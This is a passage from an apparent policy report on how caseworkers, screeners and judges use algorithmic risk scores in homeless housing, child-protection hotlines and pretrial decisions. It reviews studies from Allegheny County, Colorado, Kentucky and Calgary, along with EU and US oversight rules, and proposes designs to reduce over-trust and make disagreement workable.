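These comparisons are hard to make because nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have offended if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judge the results mixed overall. A decision also involves more than a prediction. But an agency that wants to give its workers more freedom can't assume they will use it well.

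### Coaching, and why agencies hide the weights

San Francisco hides its weights to prevent coaching, which is a good reason, because coaching one client harms another when the number of homes is fixed. A case manager who knew that needing help with daily activities added nine points could encourage a client to describe an occasional difficulty as a constant one. The extra points might move that client above a sicker one whose assessor wrote down exactly what she said. If every case manager did this, most clients would score near the top, as in the Los Angeles caseloads full of 17s, and the score would no longer distinguish between them.

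Interviewers can affect a score without trying to. Cheng and colleagues, who studied Allegheny County's housing tool, cite earlier interviews suggesting that VI-SPDAT scores depended on how skilfully staff prompted clients. A model that uses county records instead of clients' answers removes most of this variation.

It also removes most of the reason for secrecy, because a housing worker cannot change a jail record by coaching the client. The AFST is a partial exception, because a screener can sometimes change the score by adding a relative to the search or leaving one out. Even where staff fill in a questionnaire, secrecy does not fully prevent coaching. Case managers in Los Angeles could work out, without knowing the secret formula, that a client who sounded worse off would score higher.

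### What happened when Allegheny's housing decisions followed the score

Allegheny County's switch from the VI-SPDAT to AHA in 2020 let researchers examine whether following a better score more closely makes housing decisions fairer. Cheng and colleagues analysed 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the switch. To compare both periods on one scale, they calculated the AHA score that each applicant from before the switch would have had. They counted people as served once a housing programme had enrolled them, although enrolment does not always lead to a home.

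Before the switch, when nobody had seen them, AHA scores had no clear link with who got a service once the researchers had allowed for eligibility. Afterwards, each extra point was associated with roughly 35 per cent higher odds of getting a service. AHA therefore influenced decisions, but the racial gap did not close.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Share served before AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% |
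| Share served after AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Share assessed with Alt-AHA, after the switch | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Share served, among those assessed with Alt-AHA | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The gap does not seem to come from AHA itself. On the VI-SPDAT, white clients had averaged 8.4 and Black clients 7.5. After the switch to AHA, Black clients averaged slightly more than white clients, 7.1 against 6.6. Based on the published percentages, about 20 per cent of Black clients and 21 per cent of white clients assessed with AHA alone got a service. Most of the remaining gap came from the much smaller group who also answered the Alt-AHA questionnaire.

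Workers used Alt-AHA about twice as often for white clients, at 24.5 against 11.8 per cent, but most uses seem to have followed from gaps in the data, so these are not override rates. County rules require Alt-AHA when a person's records are thin, and white clients' records were thinner. Cheng and colleagues also examined the reasons workers gave in writing. For both groups, the main ones included poor data and not having lived consistently in the county. For white clients, they also included low use of services, which leaves more to the worker's judgement because she has to decide whether a short file means that the person has few problems or that the county has missed them.

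A second assessment is an advantage, whatever the reason for it, because the county keeps the higher score. Among people with both scores, the two were unrelated, and those who scored 1 to 3 on AHA typically scored higher on Alt-AHA. The questionnaire may have picked up needs that the records missed, as intended. But many people's scores would rise even if the second assessment were worthless. If Alt-AHA assigned scores from 1 to 10 at random, eight in ten people with an AHA score of 2 would get a higher score.

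The difference in service among Alt-AHA clients is harder to interpret. Only 399 people took the questionnaire, and the percentages work out to about 79 of 264 white clients and 21 of 135 Black clients served. Across the whole sample, white clients were more likely to have a disability or to count as chronically homeless, which affects the programmes a person can enter. Before adjustment, Black clients' odds of being served were a little under half those of white clients. After adjustment for score, data quality, eligibility and assessment date, they were about half, and the estimate was no longer statistically significant. This was mainly because the estimate had become less precise, since so many adjustments leave little information in a sample this small. The researchers call the evidence borderline. It doesn't establish that the county treated Black clients unfairly, though the gap remains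 largely unexplained by the factors they adjusted for.

The study is also limited because the pandemic changed both the county's programmes and its clients during the same months, and because one of the researchers led the development of AHA. Still, it is a useful warning that a fairer score may not produce fairer results even if workers follow it. According to Cheng and colleagues, workers had little power to move a client up the waiting list, but they still had to keep in touch with clients, who could lose their place if nobody reached them for 45 days.

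### Two accounts of the hotline

Workers at the county's child-maltreatment hotline had more discretion. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, a different team from the housing study's, compared hotline staff's decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and no one else. They first found that the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children under the policy, compared with nine points higher under the staff's decisions.

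The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including identification numbers that mixed up different children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with corrected data, and the main result held.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
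| Staff with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison is slightly biased against the score, because the hypothetical policy would have investigated 58 per cent of all children, well above the staff's rate. But a stricter cut-off would not have removed the difference. The "mandatory" label applied to only 26 per cent of children, and the gap between Black and white children was still almost 12 percentage points. Staff seem to have narrowed the racial gap by considering the whole report and allowing for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

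However, staff did not improve much on their own earlier record. The gap only fell from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 with it, so they mostly prevented the score from making decisions more unequal. Not every difference between the staff's decisions and the imaginary policy was a conscious disagreement, either. The AFST displayed some faulty scores during this period, and the researchers used corrected ones, so a screener who seems to have departed from a score of 17 may have seen a 12.

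The new data reversed another result. The score alone had first looked more accurate than the staff, at 51.0 per cent against 46.5, but after the correction it looked slightly less accurate, at 48.4 per cent against 50.4. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that the test measures accuracy by the outcomes the AFST predicts, which are not what screeners are trying to judge.

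Rittenhouse and colleagues object that a hotline run by the score alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the AFST without people. They compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that the county was free to investigate or close. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

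Most of the change came at the top of the scale, where the county's default is to investigate. Among reports that scored 18 to 20, the gap fell from about nine points to three. Staff had previously closed more of these high-risk reports when the children were white. The default reduced this inequality by limiting staff discretion. The gap seems to have narrowed largely because more white families were investigated, not because fewer Black families were.

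The two accounts are compatible because they make different comparisons. One compares the decisions of staff who see the score with the score alone, and the other compares them with the decisions staff make without it. They also show a disagreement about fairness. A rule that investigates everyone who scores 15 or more treats people with the same score identically, so it is completely fair by that standard, but it also produces the largest overall gap between Black and white children. Whether that gap is unjust depends on why Black children score higher. If they are in more danger, closing the gap would leave some of them unprotected. If they score higher only because their families have had more contact with the county, which keeps the records, a worker who discounts some of that history is correcting an error.

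Decisions may have become better as well as more equal. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the share of reports that staff closed, only for a child to enter foster care within six months, fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children. The share fell among high-risk reports, which suggests that the default helped staff catch some serious cases they would have missed. More high-risk investigations also ended without a removal, though some of those families may have got useful help.

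Foster care is an imperfect test, since the agency helps decide who goes into it. The overall racial gap in investigations also partly returned in later years, although the change among high-risk reports seems to have lasted. Two of the three authors built the AFST and have a financial interest in a firm that does similar work.

### When judges depart from a recommendation

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 it became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, The Intercept (2020) reports. The new system also recommended that judges let lower-risk defendants leave jail without money bail, but judges could still set it.

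The economist Alex Albright found that judges departed from the recommendations for certain types of defendants, according to a summary by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues. This made the gap between Black and white defendants wider than before, and wider than the recommendations alone would have produced. At Allegheny's hotline, by contrast, workers narrowed a racial gap. Professionals could overrule the tool in both places, so the freedom to disagree cannot by itself explain the different results.

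Part of the explanation may be that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision, a possibility raised in the Minneapolis Fed's account of Albright's work. A judge who frees someone on the system's advice has an excuse if he offends, while a judge who ignores the advice has none. If some judges feared criticism more when the defendant was Black, that excuse might have been enough to persuade them to release white defendants but not Black ones. This is a guess about motives, and a similar statewide gap could arise if Black defendants more often appeared in courts where judges ignored the recommendations for everyone.

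*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article that draws on Albright and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, blames the risk tools for the state's disparities. Albright's comparison suggests that how judges used the tools mattered at least as much, because the gap would have been smaller if judges had consistently followed them.

A judge can also improve on a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports early data from a randomised trial of a widely used pretrial risk tool. The judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations unless one counts a bad outcome, such as a new crime, as much worse than a needlessly harsh decision. The recommendations may therefore have been stricter than necessary. Only one judge took part, as Grimon and Mills point out, so the trial can't show whether most judges would do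 as well.

### A trial in which workers could ignore the score

The strongest test of a voluntary tool is a randomized trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomly assigned the households of 4,681 reported children. For roughly half the households, teams of about five workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate, and for the rest, the screen showed no score. The teams had full discretion in both groups. The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which child-protection workers do not control.

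Hospital visits for injuries were 21 per cent lower in the group with scores, at about 13 visits per 100 children compared with 17. A difference that large would arise by chance about seven times in 100 if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, and that difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. All six were lower in the group with scores, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

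The teams achieved this without investigating more families or becoming more likely to investigate children with high scores. Instead, they chose different children to investigate within each level of risk. When the team had a score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when it did not. Children whom the teams did not investigate also seem to have come to less harm afterwards when the team had a score.

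Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams that did not follow it by saving them from piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new report. The model did not use that report, so the workers always had important information that the tool lacked. Notes from the meetings fit this explanation, since teams with a score available more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed over time. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the past.

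The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children outside that 30 per cent whom workers had investigated would have been just as well off without a visit, which favours the tool. For children within the 30 per cent whom workers had not investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

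Workers using the tool did better than the tool alone under realistic assumptions, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. This is some evidence against automating the decision, but it doesn't show that workers make better decisions than the score.

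A second estimate is relevant to rules like Allegheny's, under which the highest scores lead to an investigation by default. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 and were not investigated came to much more harm than average, so a default might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the children they did not investigate at that score did only slightly worse than average, so a default would have added less. Allegheny's results suggest that a default can catch cases that unaided workers miss, and the Colorado trial suggests that an optional score might catch many of the same cases.

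The trial's evidence on race is limited. Without the tool, teams investigated lower-risk Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other lower-risk children. This difference nearly disappeared when teams had the tool. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The study also belongs to a research programme led by two of the AFST's developers.

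### When a worker's judgement adds something

The Colorado teams and the best bail judges both used relevant information that the tool did not have. The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm were also less likely to overreact to striking events. A housing worker who has seen where a man sleeps may also have information that the tool lacks. But a worker who wants to raise a client's AHA score because he keeps going to jail is counting his months in jail twice, since the model already includes them, even if she feels that her judgment of the case is more accurate than the score.

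Workers can make little use of information the tool lacks unless they have time to think about it. The Colorado tool's benefits appeared mainly in group discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes, where people could question one another. A housing assessor working alone with a queue outside has neither the time nor colleagues to question her. If her agency let her override scores but gave her no more time, she would probably do so most often for the clients who were easiest to argue for.

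Departing from the score for one client affects others more directly in housing than in child protection. A hotline can investigate one more family without closing the report on another, at least for a while, but a housing worker who moves her client up the list moves someone else down. Suppose she proves that her client's score should be 9 instead of 6, which puts him ahead of a stranger with an 8. If the stranger's 8 is correct, the list has improved. But the stranger may also have a worker who, with more time, could have shown that his score should be 10. In that case, the original scores were both wrong but ranked the two men correctly, and a well-founded exception has reversed their order. A county that reviewed only the exceptions would approve this one because it wouldn't check the stranger's score.

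## Which rules and designs curb over-trust and make disagreement workable?

Under the main EU and US rules on human review, people should be able to overrule a tool, but the rules do little about the consequences for workers who do. Agencies could help workers more by changing how they present scores and handle objections. Researchers have tested only some of these changes, and seldom in housing or child-protection offices.

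### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it in any given case. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, so a European equivalent of AHA would probably count. The Act probably doesn't cover a questionnaire with fixed points, like the VI-SPDAT, because its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

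Article 14 does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, the duties that cover this kind of system start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only once their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that does not significantly change its present tool's design therefore has more than three and a half years to comply. The same regulation weakened a duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

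Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act may be the most useful provision for a worker who disagrees with a score. It makes the agency responsible for ensuring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, according to the online guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight*. "Support" might include time to examine a case, but a manager could also take it to mean a help desk. Article 14 contains nothing about paperwork, caseloads or reprisals. The Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a caseworker who overrides a score is not reporting a breach.

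The legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the developer must make overseers aware of automation bias. Awareness is little use to someone who already doubts the score, and it may not do much to reduce over-trust either. In a flight-simulator experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

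An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. The safeguards include testing before launch, continued monitoring, training for staff who use the output, and human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*. Agencies must also offer remedies or appeals to the people affected and stop using AI that doesn't meet the requirements, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. They had a year to document compliance.

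The memo binds only federal agencies, not the counties and charities that run most of the tools in housing and child protection. Its appeals process is for members of the public. For officials who think a score is wrong, the memo provides training and perhaps, depending on how their agency interprets "oversight", the authority to act.

Homeless services have their own federal rules. HUD's 2017 *Coordinated Entry Notice* binds local planning bodies and the organisations that receive HUD's main homelessness grants. They must use a comprehensive, standardised assessment tool, according to HUD's checklist, the *CE Self Assessment Tool*. They must also write down the factors they use to set priorities and give individuals and families a way to appeal, according to the slides for HUD's *CPD Webinar on 2017 Notice*. Workers can help clients appeal, but this process gives workers no right to appeal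 themselves.

A score still doesn't have to decide priority on its own. The webinar listed case conferencing and locally chosen factors, alongside standard tools, as ways to set priorities. Slides in EveryOne Home's *190710 SCC Meeting Materials* (2019), from a local homelessness committee in California, stated that assessment tools "should not dictate prioritization" and that HUD endorsed none of them.

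US localities have recently gained more freedom to decide who gets permanent supportive housing first. In November 2025, HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) ended federal guidance on that order. In guidance dated June 2026, HUD (2026) confirmed that the 2017 notice still applies, but told localities that they could set priorities to suit local needs and revise coordinated entry accordingly. Localities that rank people strictly by score, and give workers no way to correct the score, therefore do so by choice.

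### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the protection the policies promise, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The promise still makes a faulty tool easier to adopt, because the agency can say that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that human instead of the tool or the officials who bought it.

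In Poland, for example, the ministry called its profiles advisory, which sounded like a safeguard, but clerks refused fewer than one in 100. Most of the Los Angeles officials whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed welcomed an AI matching tool on condition that people stayed involved. That condition is easy to meet on paper, so something similar could happen there.

But people have sometimes overseen a tool well. During the software fault at Allegheny County's hotline, staff investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children seem to have come to less harm when teams could see a score and were free to ignore it. Workers in both offices had their own evidence, formed a view before seeing the score and had some time to think. They could also go against the score, though this was harder at the hotline when the report carried a "mandatory" label. By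 contrast, Polish clerks had the authority to disagree but too little time to do so, and San Francisco's case managers often knew their clients well but had no power to change a score.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too general, but the burden of proof he proposes is reasonable. Under his two-stage "institutional oversight", an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

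This would deal with much of the over-trust by agencies. A city that wanted to rank people by VI-SPDAT score would have had to produce evidence that a seven-minute screen could do that, and there was hardly any. Illinois would have had to explain what "90 per cent" meant before caseworkers saw it. Evidence on oversight need not be expensive to gather. An agency could give staff 100 old cases, replace 20 of the scores with wrong ones, and count how many the staff corrected. The hotline's fault created a similar test by accident, because it showed staff wrong scores.

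The proposal would do less to reduce the burden of disagreeing, which mostly appears after launch. Reviewers in 2016 could not have seen the monthly meetings that later made supervisors wary of overriding the AFST. Tools also change. The AFST's low-risk rule became much broader after 2018, so approval of the first version would not have covered the later one. Approval would have to expire, and renewal should depend on data from daily use, such as how long it takes to override a score compared with accepting it.

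A harder objection is that Green's test applies to new tools but not to the process they would replace. Allegheny's screeners were inconsistent before the AFST, and no one had to justify that process to the public. If approval takes three years, families spend three more years under the old process. An agency could answer this objection by measuring the old process in the same way as the new one, and it would also learn whether the tool was worth having.

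The OMB memo partly addresses the problem by requiring testing and an impact assessment before launch. But it requires agencies only to provide for human oversight, not to prove that the oversight works, and agencies can grant waivers as long as they publish them.

### Eight changes an agency could make

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the score | Laboratory experiments, and field use without a comparison |
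| Showing the underlying records | One field study without a comparison |
| Discussing cases as a team | Mixed field evidence, and a laboratory result against it |
| Equal documentation for accepting and rejecting | Proposal, with experimental evidence that effort matters |
| Protected time for exceptions | Proposal |
| Answering workers' feedback | Proposal, supported by workers' accounts |
| Random audits of accepted scores | Proposal, with laboratory evidence on accountability |
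| Dropping the score | A field trial in child protection, none in housing |

### Judging before the score appears

A worker who has to decide before seeing the tool's answer can't simply adopt it. Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it interrupts quick agreement and makes people think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants chose how to lower the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

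People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, and gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

Judging first can also make people reject good advice. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer, so stubbornness may be a bigger problem than extra time.

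The Colorado teams that Eiermann and colleagues recorded already worked in this order, and they rarely deferred to a score. No one has compared them with similar teams that saw the score first.

The change would probably be more burdensome in housing. An AHA assessor meeting an applicant for the first time has no view to record. To form one, she would have to ask about his health, his history and where he sleeps, which would bring back much of the interview that applicants avoid with AHA. The change makes more sense for an outreach worker who already knows the client and could record her view in a minute.

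### Records and discussion at a Calgary shelter

The Calgary Drop-In Centre, an emergency shelter that serves nearly 7,000 people a year, provides the best example from homeless services of showing workers records instead of a score. Masrani and colleagues spent 18 months there designing an interface with the staff and studying how the staff used it.

The shelter's staff can bar a client who endangers others. A severe bar can last for months, which in a Calgary winter may put the client's life at risk. A committee of shelter, security, health and housing staff meets weekly to review all severe bars from the previous seven days, usually 20 to 40. It can keep a bar, shorten it, lift it or replace it with a condition, such as a talk with a supervisor. Members try to agree and vote if they can't.

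Staff used to search for each client's history in a database that spread it across 23 pages. The new interface has two pages. One lists the clients for the meeting, and the other shows a single client's past and current bars, staff notes, and a chart of shelter visits with the bars marked on it. Staff mostly turned down the summaries the researchers had expected them to want, such as a count of bars or a list of keywords, because they wanted to read the full notes.

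The chart helped them notice decisions that looked odd. One member described seeing a very severe bar against a man with no record of such behaviour and asking what had happened. Without the chart, the member said, "I would have just assumed, 'Yep, he's got a bar.'" That assumption resembles the weak form of automation bias, although the output came from a colleague rather than a machine.

The committee also removes one burden of disagreeing. It reviews every severe bar automatically, so nobody has to file an objection or persuade a manager to review a colleague's decision. In Allegheny County's housing system, a low score gets a second review only if a worker asks for one or the records contain little information.

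All seven people the researchers interviewed after about a year of use liked the interface, and the committee had kept using it for months while the researchers were away. But the researchers had helped build it, and they did not compare the committee's decisions before and after it was introduced or follow what happened to barred clients. The study shows that staff can make difficult decisions from well-arranged records without a score, though it does not test whether those records would help them resist a bad score.

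Records also have faults. Staff complained of notes that labelled someone "belligerent" without describing what he had done, and staff recorded trouble more readily than good behaviour. Committee members filled some of these gaps from what they knew of the client, but an assessor who had never met the client could not do this. Clients also lose some privacy when more people see the full file.

The staff were content for software to use check-in records to sort clients between the shelter's own casework services, where a mistake does less harm and is easier to reverse. They objected to using it to bar someone, because they thought the records could not show why he had acted as he did.

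Discussion takes a lot of staff time. A two-hour meeting about 20 to 40 clients allows three to six minutes for each, or 21 to 42 minutes of combined staff time if seven people attend. Calgary's members thought discussion was worthwhile because colleagues from different teams could correct one another. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score helped mainly in longer discussions. This is further evidence for talking cases through, though the longer discussions may have been about cases where a score was more useful.

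Working in a group does not necessarily prevent over-trust. In the same simulator experiment that tested training, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs of people followed wrong prompts and missed unprompted events as often as individuals did. People who share the same aid and the same beliefs have little to teach each other, so Calgary's mix of security and housing staff may matter more than the number of people involved. King County's meetings, where new staff found it hard to speak in front of senior colleagues, suggest that discussions also need a good chair.

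### Making acceptance take as much work as rejection

Some tools, like the UK's immigration tool, require staff to give a written reason only when they reject the tool's recommendation. The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe suggests that staff would override recommendations more often if accepting and rejecting them took equal effort, but no agency appears to have tested this with a public scoring tool.

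When only overrides require a written reason, disagreeing with the tool takes more work than agreeing. An agency could fix this by dropping the requirement, which would be quick but would lose information about the tool's faults, or by asking for a reason either way. At Allegheny County's hotline, which makes more than 80 decisions a day, two extra minutes for each would take nearly three hours of staff time daily, and workers would probably start pasting in the same sentence. It would take less time to ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, half of them acceptances and half overrides, and require only a single click for the rest.

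Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. At the Allegheny hotline, screeners need a second person's approval to depart from the high-risk default, but not to follow it. For reports where the screener has recorded a doubt, the county could require a supervisor's approval for both decisions or for neither.

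Requiring the same paperwork to close a high-risk report as to investigate one would not make the two choices equally comfortable, because a supervisor may still expect more blame for closing the report.

### Time for exceptions, and an answer

Protected time means hours that a manager sets aside for disputed cases, so that a worker doesn't have to take time from her other clients. Suppose an outreach team of ten requests four exceptions a month, and each takes five hours of finding the client, gathering documents and writing. The total of 20 hours, about half a working week for one person, is a modest load when shared across the team but a heavy one for a single worker.

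An agency could also give those hours to one staff member who prepares exceptions for everyone. A client's chances would then depend less on whether his worker writes well or has time. However, this person might become a second gatekeeper, and making exceptions easier would lead to more of them, each moving someone else down the list. The agency should therefore publish its criteria along with the hours.

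One US locality has written criteria of this kind. Its *Policies & Procedures* for coordinated entry offer an "Alternate Process" to people who can't complete the standard assessment because of severe mental illness, and to people whose priority is "incongruent with the actual vulnerability" that others can see. A worker there can cite a written rule that allows her to object. It is unclear how often the process succeeds.

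Workers who comment on a score also need a reply. At the Allegheny hotline, some stopped commenting because nobody answered or because the answer only defended the tool. An agency could promise that a named person will respond within, say, ten working days, with a decision and the evidence for it. Workers would then learn when their doubts are justified, and the agency would learn which faults recur. Allegheny County has published no results from the individual feedback it planned in 2024.

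A small example from Calgary shows why the evidence matters. When the committee changed a staff member's bar, the staff member at first "took it very personally", but understood the decision after a committee member showed them the data behind it. Saying only that the committee knew best would presumably have had a different effect.

Feedback based on outcomes can mislead. If a supervisor closes ten high-risk reports and one child is later hurt, her decision to close that report may still have been careful, because even a good decision leaves some risk. Feedback should address what she could have known at the time.

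### Auditing the scores that nobody questioned

If an agency reviews only overrides, its staff learn that agreeing with the tool is safe. Random audits of accepted scores would make accepting a bad score as likely to be noticed as rejecting a good one.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors than others did. What people have to answer for therefore matters, and hotline supervisors in Allegheny County felt that they had to answer for how often they disagreed with the tool, which would encourage them to defer to it.

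A small audit can be useful. Suppose a county reviews 100 randomly chosen scores that workers accepted. At three hours each, the review would take 300 hours, or around two months of one person's work. If the reviewers judge ten of the scores seriously wrong, the true rate is probably between about 6 and 17 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish a tool that fails occasionally from one that fails very often.

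It is hard to decide when a score is wrong. A later hospital stay does not by itself make a client's housing score of 4 wrong. Two reviewers who know the local services could read the file, speak to someone who has met the client, and judge his need without seeing the score. They will sometimes disagree, and the county should report how often. The county would do better to use the results to correct the tool and its rules than to rate individual staff, who may start writing their notes for the auditor if they think the audit is meant to find someone to blame.

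### Dropping the score

Removing a score prevents over-trust in it, but whether that is an improvement depends on how good the score was and what replaces it. Grimon and Mills's trial suggests that giving up a reasonably good tool may do harm. But the VI-SPDAT did little better than chance in Allegheny County, so an agency that dropped it would lose little information.

HUD requires a locality to have a standardised assessment, but its rules allow the locality to use the answers to describe a person's needs and let a case conference set the order of priority. A locality that did this would face the older problem of favouritism and many more hours of meetings.

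A less drastic option is to rank people by broad bands instead of exact scores. The county could put everyone who scores between 8 and 10 in one band and choose among them by length of wait or by lottery. A case manager would gain nothing by coaching a client to score 10 instead of 9, and a worker would have to challenge a score only when it put her client in the wrong band. Someone who scored 7 would still rank behind everyone in that band, despite being only one point below an 8. No locality has published a trial comparing this arrangement with a strict ranking.

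### What would change for the client who scored three

The Allegheny worker whose client had schizophrenia and slept in abandoned houses could not tell why he had scored 3. She also believed that she was not supposed to run the second assessment. Under these changes, since she already knew him, she would record her own view in a sentence or two before opening the score. She would no longer have to ask permission to disagree, because the county could automatically send a case for review when a worker rated someone as highly vulnerable and the score was in the bottom third.

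Her screen would show the records behind the score of 3, so she could tell whether to report missing information or argue that the model was a poor guide to his case.

She would still have to find him. Both grounds for the "Alternate Process" might apply to him, but even that process requires a signed form allowing agencies to share his information. Protected hours would let her make the visit without cancelling another client's appointment. If she were on leave, a colleague responsible for exceptions could go instead.

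A named official would then have to answer by a fixed date. The official might say no because the reviewers had compared the client with people near the top of the list and thought they were in greater danger. The worker might disagree, but she would know which evidence the reviewers had counted and whether it was worth coming back with more. At present, she can tell the client only that his score is too low.

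Random audits would matter more for another man with a score of 3 whose worker accepted it without question. No one would write a request on his behalf, so only a check on accepted scores could find his case.

None of this would create another flat. The first man might also hesitate when offered a home, as people who have spent years living outside often do. HUD's June guidance lets a locality offer the home to the next household if he isn't ready to accept it, so his worker would need time both to secure the offer and to prepare him for it.
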